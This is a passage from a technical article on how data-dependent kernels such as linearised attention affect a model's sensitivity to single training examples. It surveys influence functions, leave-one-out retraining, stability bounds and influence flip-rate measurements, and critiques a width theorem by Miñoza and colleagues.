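The earlier example of duplicates shows where the extra sensitivity arises. Under plain inner products, c identical inputs of length 1 that share nothing with the rest of the training set give the Gram matrix an eigenvalue of c. Linearised attention turns this into c³. Suppose that all the copies have the label +1. The prediction at their shared position is then

c/(c + λ) for plain inner products,  c³/(c³ + λ) for linearised attention

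The next table shows what happens when the group gains a copy.

| | From 2 to 3 copies | From 9 to 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inner products, λ = 10 | 0.167 to 0.231 | 0.474 to 0.500 |
| Linearised attention, λ = 10 | 0.444 to 0.730 | 0.986 to 0.990 |
| Linearised attention, λ = 810 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.474 to 0.552 |

With λ = 10 for both kernels, the third copy has more than four times as much effect under linearised attention as under the other kernel, and the tenth has about a seventh as much. The data-dependent kernel is more sensitive up to the fifth copy and less sensitive from the sixth onwards, because its prediction is by then close to the maximum of 1.

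Using the same λ for both kernels skews the comparison, however, because cubing also changes the size of the eigenvalues we add λ to. Setting λ = 810 for linearised attention makes the two predictions equal at nine copies. The tenth copy then moves the prediction by 0.079 under linearised attention, three times the 0.026 under plain inner products. The third copy has only a third of the effect it has under plain inner products. With these settings, linearised attention is more sensitive from the fifth copy to the twenty-first.

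The factor of three comes from the exponent. Let s be the prediction, which is also the fraction of the label that survives the ridge penalty. If s = cᵖ/(cᵖ + λ), then

ds/d(ln c) = p·s(1 − s)

with p = 1 for plain inner products and p = 3 for linearised attention. So for groups of equal size and with equal shrinkage, one more copy has about three times the effect. The expression is largest at s = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. Groups that the penalty almost wipes out and groups that it hardly touches are therefore both insensitive to one more copy. Changing λ or the exponent decides which groups fall in between.

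The eigenvalue c³ is the number of labelled copies, c, times the square of the number of copies used to compute C, so the direct effect contributes one factor of c and the kernel effect contributes two. Adding a copy without a label isolates the kernel effect. With λ = 10, an unlabelled third copy raises the prediction from 0.444 to 0.643, and giving it the label +1 raises the prediction to 0.730.

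Flipping one of the c labels from +1 to −1, however, does not change C, and it moves the prediction by 2s/c under either kernel. At equal shrinkage, linearised attention therefore makes the prediction no more sensitive to a false label on an existing copy than plain inner products do. But with λ = 10 for both, flipping one of ten labels moves the prediction by 0.20 under linearised attention and by 0.10 under plain inner products, because linearised attention shrinks every label less, including the false one.

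Linearised attention reduces sensitivity along weak directions, because cubing shrinks eigenvalues below 1 and the penalty then suppresses those directions more. In the worked example, much of x₁'s leverage came from the weak direction, and its leverage falls from 0.70 to 0.50 under linearised attention with the same λ. Linearised attention therefore shifts sensitivity from some examples to others and does not necessarily increase it for all of them.

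The counting example also depends on the length of Cx. If c identical inputs share nothing with the others, C makes each of them c times as long. Rescaling them to length 1 gives the same kernel as plain inner products, so the difference disappears. The effect of normalised attention must therefore come from training inputs that overlap only partly.

### The benefit for predictions

The same change in the eigenvalues can make predictions more accurate. Ridge regression removes a fraction λ/(μ + λ) of the target's component along a direction with eigenvalue μ. The squared error from this shrinkage is the sum of (λ/(μⱼ + λ))²tⱼ² over directions j, where tⱼ is now the target's component along direction j. If the labels vary mostly along directions with large eigenvalues, enlarging those eigenvalues reduces this error.

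The next table gives the fraction that λ = 0.2 removes in the worked example. It includes the cubic polynomial kernel, (xᵀx′)³, which cubes each entry of G separately instead of cubing the matrix.

| Kernel | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Cubic polynomial | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Linearised attention | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Linearised attention keeps almost all of what x₁ and x₂ have in common and discards almost all of their difference. This helps if the difference is noise, but if two classes differ mainly along a weak direction, it removes the information needed to tell them apart.

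Minoza and colleagues argue that linearised attention has no larger shrinkage error than the cubic polynomial kernel under two conditions. Most of the target must lie along the top eigenvectors of G, and the cubed eigenvalues of G must be at least as large as the corresponding eigenvalues of the polynomial kernel. They describe the result as directional and say that it can reverse when the second condition fails. Part of their proof is also only qualitative, because they state that the target will generally spread over weaker directions of the polynomial kernel but do not calculate by how much. The comparison with plain inner products is simpler because both kernels have the same eigenvectors. At equal λ, linearised attention shrinks a direction less than the plain inner-product kernel does if and only if that direction's eigenvalue in G is above 1.

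### Feedback from labels

When the labels help to determine the kernel, they affect the prediction twice. Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, calculate this for Bayesian networks, which start from a probability distribution over their parameters and update it using the training data. Before any labels arrive, such a network is equivalent to a mixture of many kernel predictors with different kernels. The labels then shift the mixture towards kernels under which they would have been likely. For a given Gram matrix K, the log-probability of the labels is, apart from a constant,

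−½yᵀAy − ½ ln det(K + λI)

The derivative of the log-probability with respect to K is ½(ααᵀ − A). Fischer and colleagues show that the labels act on the last layer's kernel through this derivative, which pushes the kernel towards yyᵀ. In that matrix, two examples have a similarity of 1 if their labels (+1 or −1) match and −1 if they differ. Methods that tune a bandwidth or a deep kernel by maximising the same log-probability follow the same derivative.

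The pull on the similarity between two examples can depend on the label of a third. In the worked example with plain inner products, α = (2, −0.5, 2.5), so the pull on the similarity between x₂ and x₃ is ½ × (−0.5) × 2.5 = −0.63. Changing the label of x₁ from 2 to −2 changes α₂ to 3.5 and the pull to 4.38. The new similarities then change α, which changes the pull again. Because of this feedback, the effect of changing several labels together generally differs from the sum of their separate effects. The two are equal under a kernel that ignores labels.

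Feedback can make a false label either more or less harmful, depending on the input at which we evaluate the model. As a crude model, take two inputs of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8, and suppose that training moves their Gram matrix a fifth of the way towards yyᵀ. Their similarity becomes 0.84 if both labels are +1, and 0.44 if the second label is −1. The fits with λ = 0.2 are as follows.

| | Fixed kernel | Kernel moved towards labels |
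|---|---|---|
| First input, both labels +1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First input, second label flipped | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Second input, second label flipped | −0.50 | −0.74 |

The adapted kernel assigns the two inputs a lower similarity when their labels disagree. The false label therefore does less harm to the prediction at the neighbouring input, but the model fits the false label more closely. This analysis covers only the two training inputs, and the effect on a new input depends on how the learned kernel extends to it.

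In the theory of Fischer and colleagues, how far the kernel moves depends on the number of training examples and the width of the network. The labels' influence on the kernel grows with the number of examples, while the starting distribution limits this change more strongly as the width grows. The kernel therefore changes noticeably when the two numbers are comparable. If the width tends to infinity and the training set stays the same size, the labels' influence becomes negligible and the kernel stays fixed.

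Infinitely wide networks can still learn features and adapt their kernels to the training data, though, if their outputs are scaled differently. For such networks, with squared loss and noisy training, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, obtain the predictor Φ(x)ᵀ(Φ + λI)⁻¹y, which has the form of kernel ridge regression. Here Φ is the kernel formed by the last hidden layer, and λ depends on the weight penalty and the amount of noise. The labels also appear in the optimisation problem that determines Φ, multiplied by the square of a constant that sets the strength of feature learning. As this constant tends to zero, the labels drop out and the kernel is fixed again.

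The two-route formula assumes that the trained model is a kernel ridge predictor with its final kernel. Lauditi and colleagues tested a related prediction for training without noise, using a two-layer network of width 5,000 and 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Regression with the final NTK reproduced the network's predictions well only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They add that earlier studies often found a good match between trained networks and their final NTK, but that nobody has a complete theory of when to expect one.

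### Total stability

The bounds in the previous section assumed that the kernel stays the same when the training set changes. Total stability theorems remove that assumption by bounding the joint effect of changing the data, the ridge parameter and the kernel. Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, prove the most general version. As in the earlier bounds, the method minimises an average loss plus λ̄‖f‖², so that λ = nλ̄. For two predictors f₁ and f₂, they show that at every input x

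|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ (L/λ̄) · (κ²D + κ²|λ̄₁ − λ̄₂|/λ̄ + ½Δ + κ√Δ)

Here L is the largest slope of the loss, λ̄ is the smaller of the two penalties λ̄₁ and λ̄₂, and κ² is the largest value of k(x, x) under either kernel. D measures how much the two training sets differ, and is at most 2/n if they differ in one of n examples. Δ is the largest difference between the two kernels over all pairs of inputs.

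The theorem requires bounded kernels and a convex loss with limited slope, which excludes plain squared loss. It holds for any λ̄ above zero. It takes Δ as given, so applying it to a data-dependent kernel requires a separate argument about how much one example can change that kernel.

For linearised attention, we can supply the argument if we replace the sum C with the average C/n. If all inputs have length 1, replacing one of them changes C/n by at most 1/n, so no similarity changes by more than 2/n. With n = 10,000, λ̄ = 0.1 and L = 1, D contributes 0.002 to the bound and Δ contributes 0.142. Δ contributes more because of the square root, which also makes this guarantee shrink only as 1/√n, whereas the bound for a fixed kernel shrinks as 1/n.

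Christmann and colleagues had earlier proved a bound without the square root, but under stricter conditions. The slope of the loss must change smoothly, and λ̄ must exceed a threshold that depends on the kernel and the loss. For logistic loss and κ = 1 the threshold is 1/8, so with 10,000 examples the λ in K + λI would have to be above 1,250. Köhler and Christmann consider the threshold unsatisfactory because the predictor converges to the best possible one only if λ̄ tends to zero as the training set grows. A further theorem by Christmann and colleagues allows any λ̄, but only if one of the two kernels can represent every function that the other can.

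The square root is also unnecessary for ridge regression, at least when the labels are bounded. Minoza and colleagues use the identity α′ − α = −(K′ + λI)⁻¹(K′ − K)α for a change from K to K′ with the same labels. Since (K′ + λI)⁻¹ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1/λ, the change in α is at most proportional to the change in K. Substituting this into f(x) = k(x)ᵀα shows that, for labels between −1 and 1, any prediction changes by at most Δ/λ̄ + κ²Δ/λ̄². This bound is 0.022 instead of 0.142 in the example with 10,000 inputs, and it shrinks as 1/n. The slower rate may therefore come more from the theorem's generality than from the kernel's dependence on the data.

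These rates assume a fixed λ̄, which is a strong penalty for linearised attention. The averaged kernel has the Gram matrix G³/n², so setting λ̄ = 0.1 is equivalent to adding 0.1n³ to the diagonal of G³. A direction that accounts for half of the squared length of all the inputs would keep 56% of its signal, and one that accounts for a tenth would keep 1%.

For a tuned bandwidth γ̂, Christmann and colleagues show that the kernel changes at most in proportion to the change in γ̂, if the inputs lie in a bounded region and γ̂ stays above some minimum. If no two inputs are more than 1 apart and γ̂ is at least 1, changing γ̂ by 0.01 changes no similarity by more than 0.0086. With λ̄ = 0.1 and κ = L = 1, Köhler and Christmann's bound still allows a change of that size to move a prediction by 0.97. Christmann and colleagues' result does not limit how much γ̂ itself moves when one example changes.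 A single example can make a grid search switch from one value to the next if the two were almost tied.

Hard choices of this kind can make a prediction change abruptly. Köhler and Christmann give an example of a model that splits the input space into two regions and fits a separate predictor in each, which is much like setting the similarity across the border to zero. The labels were −1 on the left and +1 on the right, plus noise. Moving only the border, from 0 to 0.05, changed the prediction by up to 0.95 near the border but by about 0.06 on average. They conclude that no useful bound on the largest change is possible when the regions differ, and prove bounds on the average change instead.

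## How is sensitivity to single examples measured?

The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a neural network is slow, and the result varies from run to run, so researchers usually estimate the influence from a single trained model. Only some of these estimates include the kernel effect.

### Leave-one-out retraining

For a test input x with true label y, the influence of training example i, as defined earlier, is

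Iᵢ = ½(f₋ᵢ(x) − y)² − ½(f(x) − y)²

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained without the example. The architecture and training settings stay fixed. The kernel does not, because training without the example produces a new one, so the result contains both the direct effect and the kernel effect.

Scoring n examples takes at least n further training runs, and one run per example may not be enough. Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the random seed can significantly affect an example's influence. If the prediction at x varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing the example changes the average prediction by 0.01, then measuring that change with a standard error of 0.005 takes 200 runs with the example and 200 without it. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning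 Are Fragile* that even influence values from actual retraining could be noisy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

Leave-one-out retraining also doesn't measure the combined influence of redundant examples. In the earlier example, removing any one of the ten copies barely changed the prediction, although the prediction depended entirely on the group.

The memorisation score, which Feldman introduced, makes the same comparison for the example's own label:

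mem(i) = P(f classifies xᵢ as yᵢ) − P(f₋ᵢ classifies xᵢ as yᵢ)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means the model gets the label right only if the example is in the training set. The score also includes the kernel effect. It does not measure the example's effect on other inputs, and estimating it requires many training runs with and without each example.

### The influence function

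The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning, replaces removal with a small change in the example's weight. At the trained parameters, the gradient of the average training loss is zero. Giving example i a little extra weight ε adds ε∇L(train) to that gradient, where L(train) is the loss on the example. The parameters then move until the gradient is zero again. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, so the move is approximately −εH⁻¹∇L(train). Per unit of extra weight, the loss on the test input changes by

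−∇L(test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(train)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so we multiply this quantity by −1/n to estimate Iᵢ.

The formula needs only one trained model, but H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with ten million parameters has an H with 10¹⁴ entries. Programs therefore compute H⁻¹∇L(test) without storing H, using an iterative method that only multiplies H by vectors. This computation is done once per test input, and its result can be used to score every training example.

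The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that the parameters move only slightly. Kernel ridge regression satisfies the first assumption, but removing an example can still move the parameters too far to satisfy the second. The next table shows effects on the prediction for the earlier three-example dataset, with a fixed kernel and λ = 0.2.

| Example | Leverage | Influence-function estimate | Effect of actual removal |
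|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| x₂ | 0.70 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| x₃ | 0.83 | 0.33 | 2.00 |

Each estimate multiplies the label weight by the training error, whereas the exact formula uses the leave-one-out error. The estimate is therefore 1 − hᵢ times the exact value, where hᵢ is the example's leverage. The difference is negligible when the leverage is 0.01 but large for an isolated example, which has high leverage.

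Like actual removal, the influence function is a poor guide to label changes, because it multiplies label weights by training errors, and a well-supported example has a training error close to zero. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) gives this product in its title, where the "target-response Jacobian" is the table of label weights and the residuals are the training errors. The paper also states that for classifiers with several classes, the influence function predicts the same effect whichever class a label changes to.

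### The NTK version

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *Extending Kernel Trick to Influence Functions*, rewrite the influence function so that its cost depends on the size of the dataset instead of the size of the model. They start from a linearised network, in which the output changes in proportion to the parameters and the gradients stay fixed. When an example leaves the training set of such a model, the change in the parameters is always a combination of the training examples' gradients. It is therefore enough to find the change Δα in the coefficients of that combination:

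f₋ᵢ(x) − f(x) ≈ k(x)ᵀΔα

Here k(x) is the vector of NTK values between x and the training inputs. The removed example's coefficient must fall to zero, which determines part of Δα. Sun and Valaee also use the Hessian of the remaining data. This makes the result exact for a linearised model with squared loss, so it no longer omits the factor of 1 − hᵢ.

The method works even for networks with infinitely many parameters, but it requires a matrix with a row and a column for each combination of training example and output. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and ten classes, this matrix would have 3.6 × 10¹¹ entries. The method is also limited to networks that stay close to their linearisation throughout training.

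Minoza and colleagues apply a similar approach to networks outside the kernel regime. They compute the NTK from the trained network's gradients and insert it into the closed-form leave-one-out formula. This measures how the prediction would change if a training example were removed and the kernel stayed at its trained value.

### What a frozen kernel leaves out

Suppose the network f(x) = uvx, with parameters u and v, is trained on a single example at x = 1 with label y. Training minimises (uv − y)² + λ(u² + v²) with λ = 0.2. The solution has u = v and uv = y − λ, so a label of 1 gives a prediction of 0.8. If we raise the label to 1.1 and retrain, the prediction rises by 0.1, to 0.9.

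The gradient at x = 1 is (v, u), so the trained NTK has the value u² + v² = 1.6 for this input with itself. If we freeze the kernel at this value, kernel ridge regression changes the prediction by 1.6/(1.6 + 0.2) = 0.89 per unit change in the label, which gives an increase of 0.089. The other 0.011 of the full 0.1 increase comes from the change in the kernel. The higher label makes both parameters larger, which raises the kernel value to 1.8 and reduces the shrinkage.

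The influence function with the full Hessian gives the correct 0.1. The full Hessian includes the second derivatives of the network's output, which describe how the gradients, and hence the NTK, change with the parameters. Many approximations drop these second derivatives to save computation, which is equivalent to freezing the kernel.

### The smallest set that reverses a conclusion

Knowing how few examples a conclusion depends on can be more useful than knowing how much each one matters. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for the smallest set S of examples whose removal before fitting would reverse the conclusion, for instance by changing the sign of a regression coefficient.

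Trying every set of examples is impossible for most datasets, since 1,000 examples contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of size ten. Broderick and colleagues instead add up influence-function estimates, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion. They can then refit the model once without those examples. If the conclusion reverses, they have shown that removing that many examples is enough.

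If the method finds no small set, the conclusion may still be fragile, because adding up separate estimates ignores interactions between examples. These interactions accounted for almost all of the effect of removing the ten copies. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) therefore studies algorithms that can also prove that no small set exists. It reports that such proofs remain computationally difficult for regressions with three or more dimensions.

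The next table compares the measures so far.

| Measure | Main cost | Kernel effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | At least one training run per example | Included |
| Memorisation score | Many runs with and without each example | Included |
| Influence function with full Hessian | One large linear system per test input | Included for small changes |
| NTK version | A matrix that grows with the square of the dataset | Left out |
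| Smallest reversing set | A search over sets, or estimates and one refit | Included in the refit |

### How stable the influence scores are

The influence scores may themselves change when the training data change slightly. Minoza and colleagues measure this with the influence flip rate, as follows:

1. Train the model, choose a test input and compute the influence Iᵢ of every training example on it.
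2. Select the 10% of training examples with the highest influence.
3. Perturb training inputs with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps to increase the loss. It keeps every pixel within 0.03 of its original value.
4. Compute the influence scores again.
5. Count the selected examples whose influence has changed sign, and divide by the number selected.

The flip rate uses only the signs. To see what this leaves out, let eᵢ = f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) be the effect of example i on the prediction. Expanding the squares in the definition of influence gives

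Iᵢ = eᵢ(y − f(x)) + ½eᵢ²

The sign of Iᵢ therefore depends on whether the prediction is above or below the true label. The table below uses invented numbers, with a true label of 1 and a starting prediction of 0.98. The last two columns show two possible perturbations, which we assume leave the effects eᵢ unchanged. The influence values are in units of 0.0001.

| Example | Effect eᵢ | Influence at f(x) = 0.98 | Influence at f(x) = 1.02 | Influence at f(x) = −1 |
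|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.050 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 1,012.5 |
| b | 0.020 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 402.0 |
| c | 0.015 | 4.1 | −1.9 | 301.1 |
| d | 0.010 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 200.5 |
| Flip rate | | | 75% | 0% |
| Spearman correlation | | | 0.2 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top two | | | 50% | 100% |

A high flip rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large change in the prediction. When the prediction moves from 0.98 to 1.02, three of the four examples flip from helpful to harmful, because they now push the prediction further past its target. The change is small and the predicted class stays the same. A successful attack that moves the prediction to −1 leaves the flip rate at zero, because the examples that push the prediction upwards become even more helpful.

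The table also includes two other measures that Minoza and colleagues use. Spearman's correlation compares the rankings before and after the perturbation. If dᵢ is the change in the rank of example i, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ equals 1 if the ranking of training examples by influence stays the same and −1 if it reverses. In a large training set, most examples have almost no influence on a given prediction, so their order may be mostly noise, and ρ can be low even if the most influential examples keep their places. Top-K overlap avoids this by counting how many of the K most influential examples remain in the top K. It ignores order within the top K, and it can drop when two examples near the cut-off swap places.

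All three measures are limited by the scores they compare. If the scores come from a frozen NTK, each score leaves out how removing its example would change the kernel. The comparison can still reflect a change in the kernel if the analyst recomputes the kernel after perturbing the data. A score's sign can therefore flip because the kernel changed, because the moved inputs affected the score directly or, as in the table, because a prediction crossed its label.

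Minoza and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't depend on a particular attack. Let L be the kernel's Lipschitz constant, which they define through the largest change in the list k(x) when x moves by a distance of at most 1. Moving one training input by ε changes the coefficients α = (K + λI)⁻¹y by at most

2ε · L‖y‖/λ²

The bound follows from the identity for α′ − α in the previous section. It takes little compute because it needs only L, the labels and λ, but it can be very loose. In the three-example dataset with plain inner products, L = 1.34, ‖y‖ = 3.74 and λ = 0.2. For ε = 0.01 the bound is 2.5, but no move of length 0.01 changes α by more than about 0.07.

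Minoza and colleagues call α the influence vector, but its coefficients differ from the changes in loss that the flip rate is based on. The bound therefore doesn't rule out sign flips, which can happen after a tiny change if an influence is close to zero. The proof also includes only the row and column of K for the moved input, so it doesn't cover a data-dependent kernel.

*Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that an adversary can also shift a model's influence scores in a chosen direction by making small changes to the model, without touching the training data. The experiments were on logistic regression models, some of which used image features from a neural network.

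### Do the estimates match retraining?

Basu and colleagues compared the influence function with retraining on networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a test flower on which the model had a high loss. They calculated the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual influence for the top sixth of the training examples. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. In another comparison, increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also worse for deeper networks, whose loss had higher curvature.

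Retraining in these experiments meant continuing from the trained parameters. A network that starts again from new random parameters can end up at a different minimum, which a local formula cannot predict. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five terms. They found that the estimates often match a different quantity well, namely the change in the model when the example's weight is reduced and a penalty keeps the parameters and predictions near their current values. Part of the earlier disagreement was therefore about which kind of retraining the estimates should match.

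A newer approach differentiates through the whole training run. The final prediction depends on the weight of each training example at every step, so the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to those weights. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates this derivative exactly by working backwards through training, without inverting a Hessian or assuming that training has reached a minimum. Because the calculation follows all the changes in the parameters, it includes the kernel effect to first order. It requires a smooth training procedure and takes T + T log(T) training steps for a run of T steps. With T = 10,000 and logarithms to base 2, this is about 14 times as many steps as ordinary training, but it scores every training example for one prediction.

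According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this derivative "near-perfectly predicts" how changing the training set affects a test prediction's loss, whereas earlier estimates often matched retraining poorly. But each new prediction needs another backward pass through training. The paper proposes two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that treat the scores for many predictions as one large matrix and estimate it from a limited number of passes.

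The derivative describes one training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) contrasts this with conventional attribution, which predicts the average effect on freshly initialised models. It tests its scores by resuming training from a saved state with the data in the same order. High accuracy in such a test does not imply that the same examples matter most under another seed.

The linear datamodeling score is a common test of how accurate influence estimates are. An analyst trains models on many random subsets of the data, predicts each model's loss by adding up influence scores, and calculates the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses. For GPT-2, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training text, and averages the correlation over test passages. The score measures how well the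 estimates predict the combined effect of many examples, so it does not isolate the effect of removing one. It also ignores the size of the effects because it compares only ranks. In the earlier table for x₁, x₂ and x₃, the influence function ranks the three effects perfectly, although its estimates are a sixth to a third of the true values.

### Limits on how far the scores can move

Li and colleagues try to prove that an influence ranking will survive small changes in the training data. For models with a convex loss, they derive an interval that contains the leave-one-out influence, up to second-order terms. For neural networks they use a score from TRAK, a method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023:

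TRAK(x, xᵢ) = φ(x)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(xᵢ)

Here φ is the gradient of the network's output, and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training examples plus a ridge term. If the ridge term is λ/n, the score is n times the label weight under a frozen NTK. The score leaves out the training error and the kernel effect.

Li and colleagues measure a change in the dataset by its Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one dataset into the other. If a score changes by at most L per unit of this distance, then after a change of size ε it stays within an interval of εL on either side of its original value, up to second-order terms. When the intervals for two scores don't overlap, Li and colleagues certify which score is larger.

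The constant L depends on leverage. To see why, let ψ = Q^(−1/2)φ, so that the score is the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(xᵢ). The squared length of ψ(xᵢ) is the self-influence φ(xᵢ)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(xᵢ), which is n times the leverage. Giving a new point z a small weight t changes Q, and the part of the resulting change in the score that depends on z is

−t(ψ(x)ᵀψ(z))(ψ(z)ᵀψ(xᵢ))

If z moves by a distance d in these coordinates, the product of the two brackets changes by at most 2‖ψ(x)‖‖ψ(xᵢ)‖Rd, where R is the greatest length of ψ in the training set. This gives the bound in their theorem:

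L ≤ 2‖ψ(x)‖ · ‖ψ(xᵢ)‖ · R

Each factor is the square root of a self-influence, so the bound is larger for examples with high leverage. Li and colleagues describe self-influence as "precisely" the Lipschitz constant, but their theorem gives only an upper limit.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained only the last layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The condition number of Q was 271,000. They report that the weak directions, which Q⁻¹ magnifies, inflate the ordinary bound by a factor of 10,000. They avoid this by measuring distances between the vectors ψ instead of the gradients φ, and call the result the natural distance.

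| Distance | Lipschitz constant L | Certified ranking pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | 77.1 million | 0% |
| Natural | 1.01 million | 68.7% |

The two constants differ by a factor of 76. The theory predicts a ratio that grows with the square root of the condition number, which would be about 500 here.

Changing the distance also changes which datasets the certificate covers. In the next table, φ(xᵢ) moves along one direction while Q stays fixed. The score then changes by the test input's coordinate times the length of the move, divided by the eigenvalue.

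| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of Q | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Test input's coordinate | 1 | 0.01 |
| Largest move within an ordinary distance of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Resulting change in score | 0.1 | 10 |
| Largest move within a natural distance of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Resulting change in score | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the natural distance, a move along the weak direction is a hundred times longer, so a certificate with the same radius covers only a hundredth as much movement in that direction. The rise from 0% to 68.7% therefore means that most of the rankings are provably stable under changes that follow the data's existing variation, not that they have become more stable under the same changes. This restriction is reasonable for ordinary sampling noise, but an attacker may be able to move an example along a weak direction.

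The experiment on the certificate trained only the last layer, on fixed image features, so it doesn't cover changes in a learned representation. The certificate's algorithm also caps the self-influence of unusual test inputs at twice the largest value in the training set. Li and colleagues call this cap conservative, but it makes the intervals for those inputs narrower than the theorem requires.

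In a separate check on MNIST with a two-layer network, removing the highest-scoring examples increased the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random examples.

To test whether self-influence can find wrong labels, Li and colleagues corrupted 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels, a tenth of the total, and ranked all the training images by self-influence. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.970, which means a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a randomly chosen correct one 97% of the time. Checking the top 20% of images would find 94.1% of the wrong labels. The average self-influence of mislabelled images was 5.12 times that of the others.

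Li and colleagues attribute this to mislabelled images lying in sparse regions of the feature space. With frozen features, however, changing an image's label changes neither its position in that space nor its ordinary leverage. Self-influence can detect a wrong label only if the gradient φ depends on the label. It would if φ were the gradient of the output for the labelled class, because self-influence would then measure how unusual an image is among images with the same label.

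## Do networks whose kernels adapt depend more on single examples?

A kernel that adapts to the training data can make a network depend more on some examples and less on others. Miñoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Influence Malleability in Linearized Attention*, argue that it increases dependence overall, at least for linearised attention. This citation is to the first version of their paper. They later changed some of the numbers and proofs.

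The study compared two small image classifiers. Both have a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The plain network receives the images directly, while the attention network receives them after linearised attention and rescaling to length 1. Training adjusts only the hidden layer.

The main result is the influence flip rate, the percentage of the most helpful tenth of training examples whose influence changes sign after an attack on the training inputs. The next table gives the rates from the revised version. Fashion-MNIST contains clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Adversarial training means training on images altered to increase the loss.

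| Dataset | Plain network | Attention network | Plain, adversarial training | Attention, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3 | 28.9 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15.0 | 31.2 | 42.9 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 38.6 |

The attention network's flip rate is 2 to 9 times the plain network's under ordinary training, but the two rates are almost equal under adversarial training. Miñoza and colleagues explain the gap under ordinary training with a theorem about width, from which they conclude that the attention network cannot enter the kernel regime at any realistic size.

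### The width theorem

At the start of training, the NTK of a network with m hidden units is an average of m random matrices, one for each unit. The theorem estimates how large m must be for this average to come close to its value at infinite width. Let μ₁ and μₙ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G, and κ = μ₁/μₙ its condition number. Attention turns G into G³, so the eigenvalues that matter are μ₁³ and μₙ³. The proof has three steps:

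1. A standard inequality for averages of random matrices limits the gap between the two kernels to a constant times μ₁³√(n ln n/m).
2. The smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is at least μₙ³/2.
3. The gap is therefore at most a fraction ε of that eigenvalue if m is at least 4κ⁶n ln n/ε², up to a constant.

Miñoza and colleagues measured condition numbers κ of about 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10. The factor κ⁶ alone is about 3 × 10¹⁸ for MNIST and 4 × 10²³ for CIFAR-10, while their widest network had 4,096 units.

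However, step 1 gives only an upper limit on the gap, so step 3 finds a width that is large enough, but a much smaller one may also be enough. In an appendix to the revision, Miñoza and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is a sufficient condition, and that confirming the impossibility is not an artefact of the proof would require a matching lower bound.

Applying the same three steps to the plain network shows how loose the requirement is. Without attention, the eigenvalues are not cubed, and the required width becomes 4κ²n ln n/ε². For MNIST's 60,000 training images and ε = 1, this is about 4 × 10¹², nearly a billion times the width of the largest network tested. Yet Miñoza and colleagues report that the plain network approaches its infinite-width limit. The requirement they state for it is far smaller only because they treat the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix as constants, even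 though both networks start from the same images.

Step 2 also fails for the datasets in the experiments. They contain more images than pixels per image, so G has zero eigenvalues and the step shows only that the smallest eigenvalue is at least zero. The revision uses the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of G instead, but the inequality behind step 2 does not allow this. The infinite-width NTK multiplies each entry of G³ by a further factor, which can turn zero eigenvalues into very small positive ones.

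Even a correct value for the smallest eigenvalue would be too strict a standard for kernel ridge regression. The predictor divides by μ + λ, so kernel errors much smaller than λ barely change it. A direction with a very small eigenvalue can make κ very large without noticeably affecting predictions.

### Whether the cubing survives normalisation

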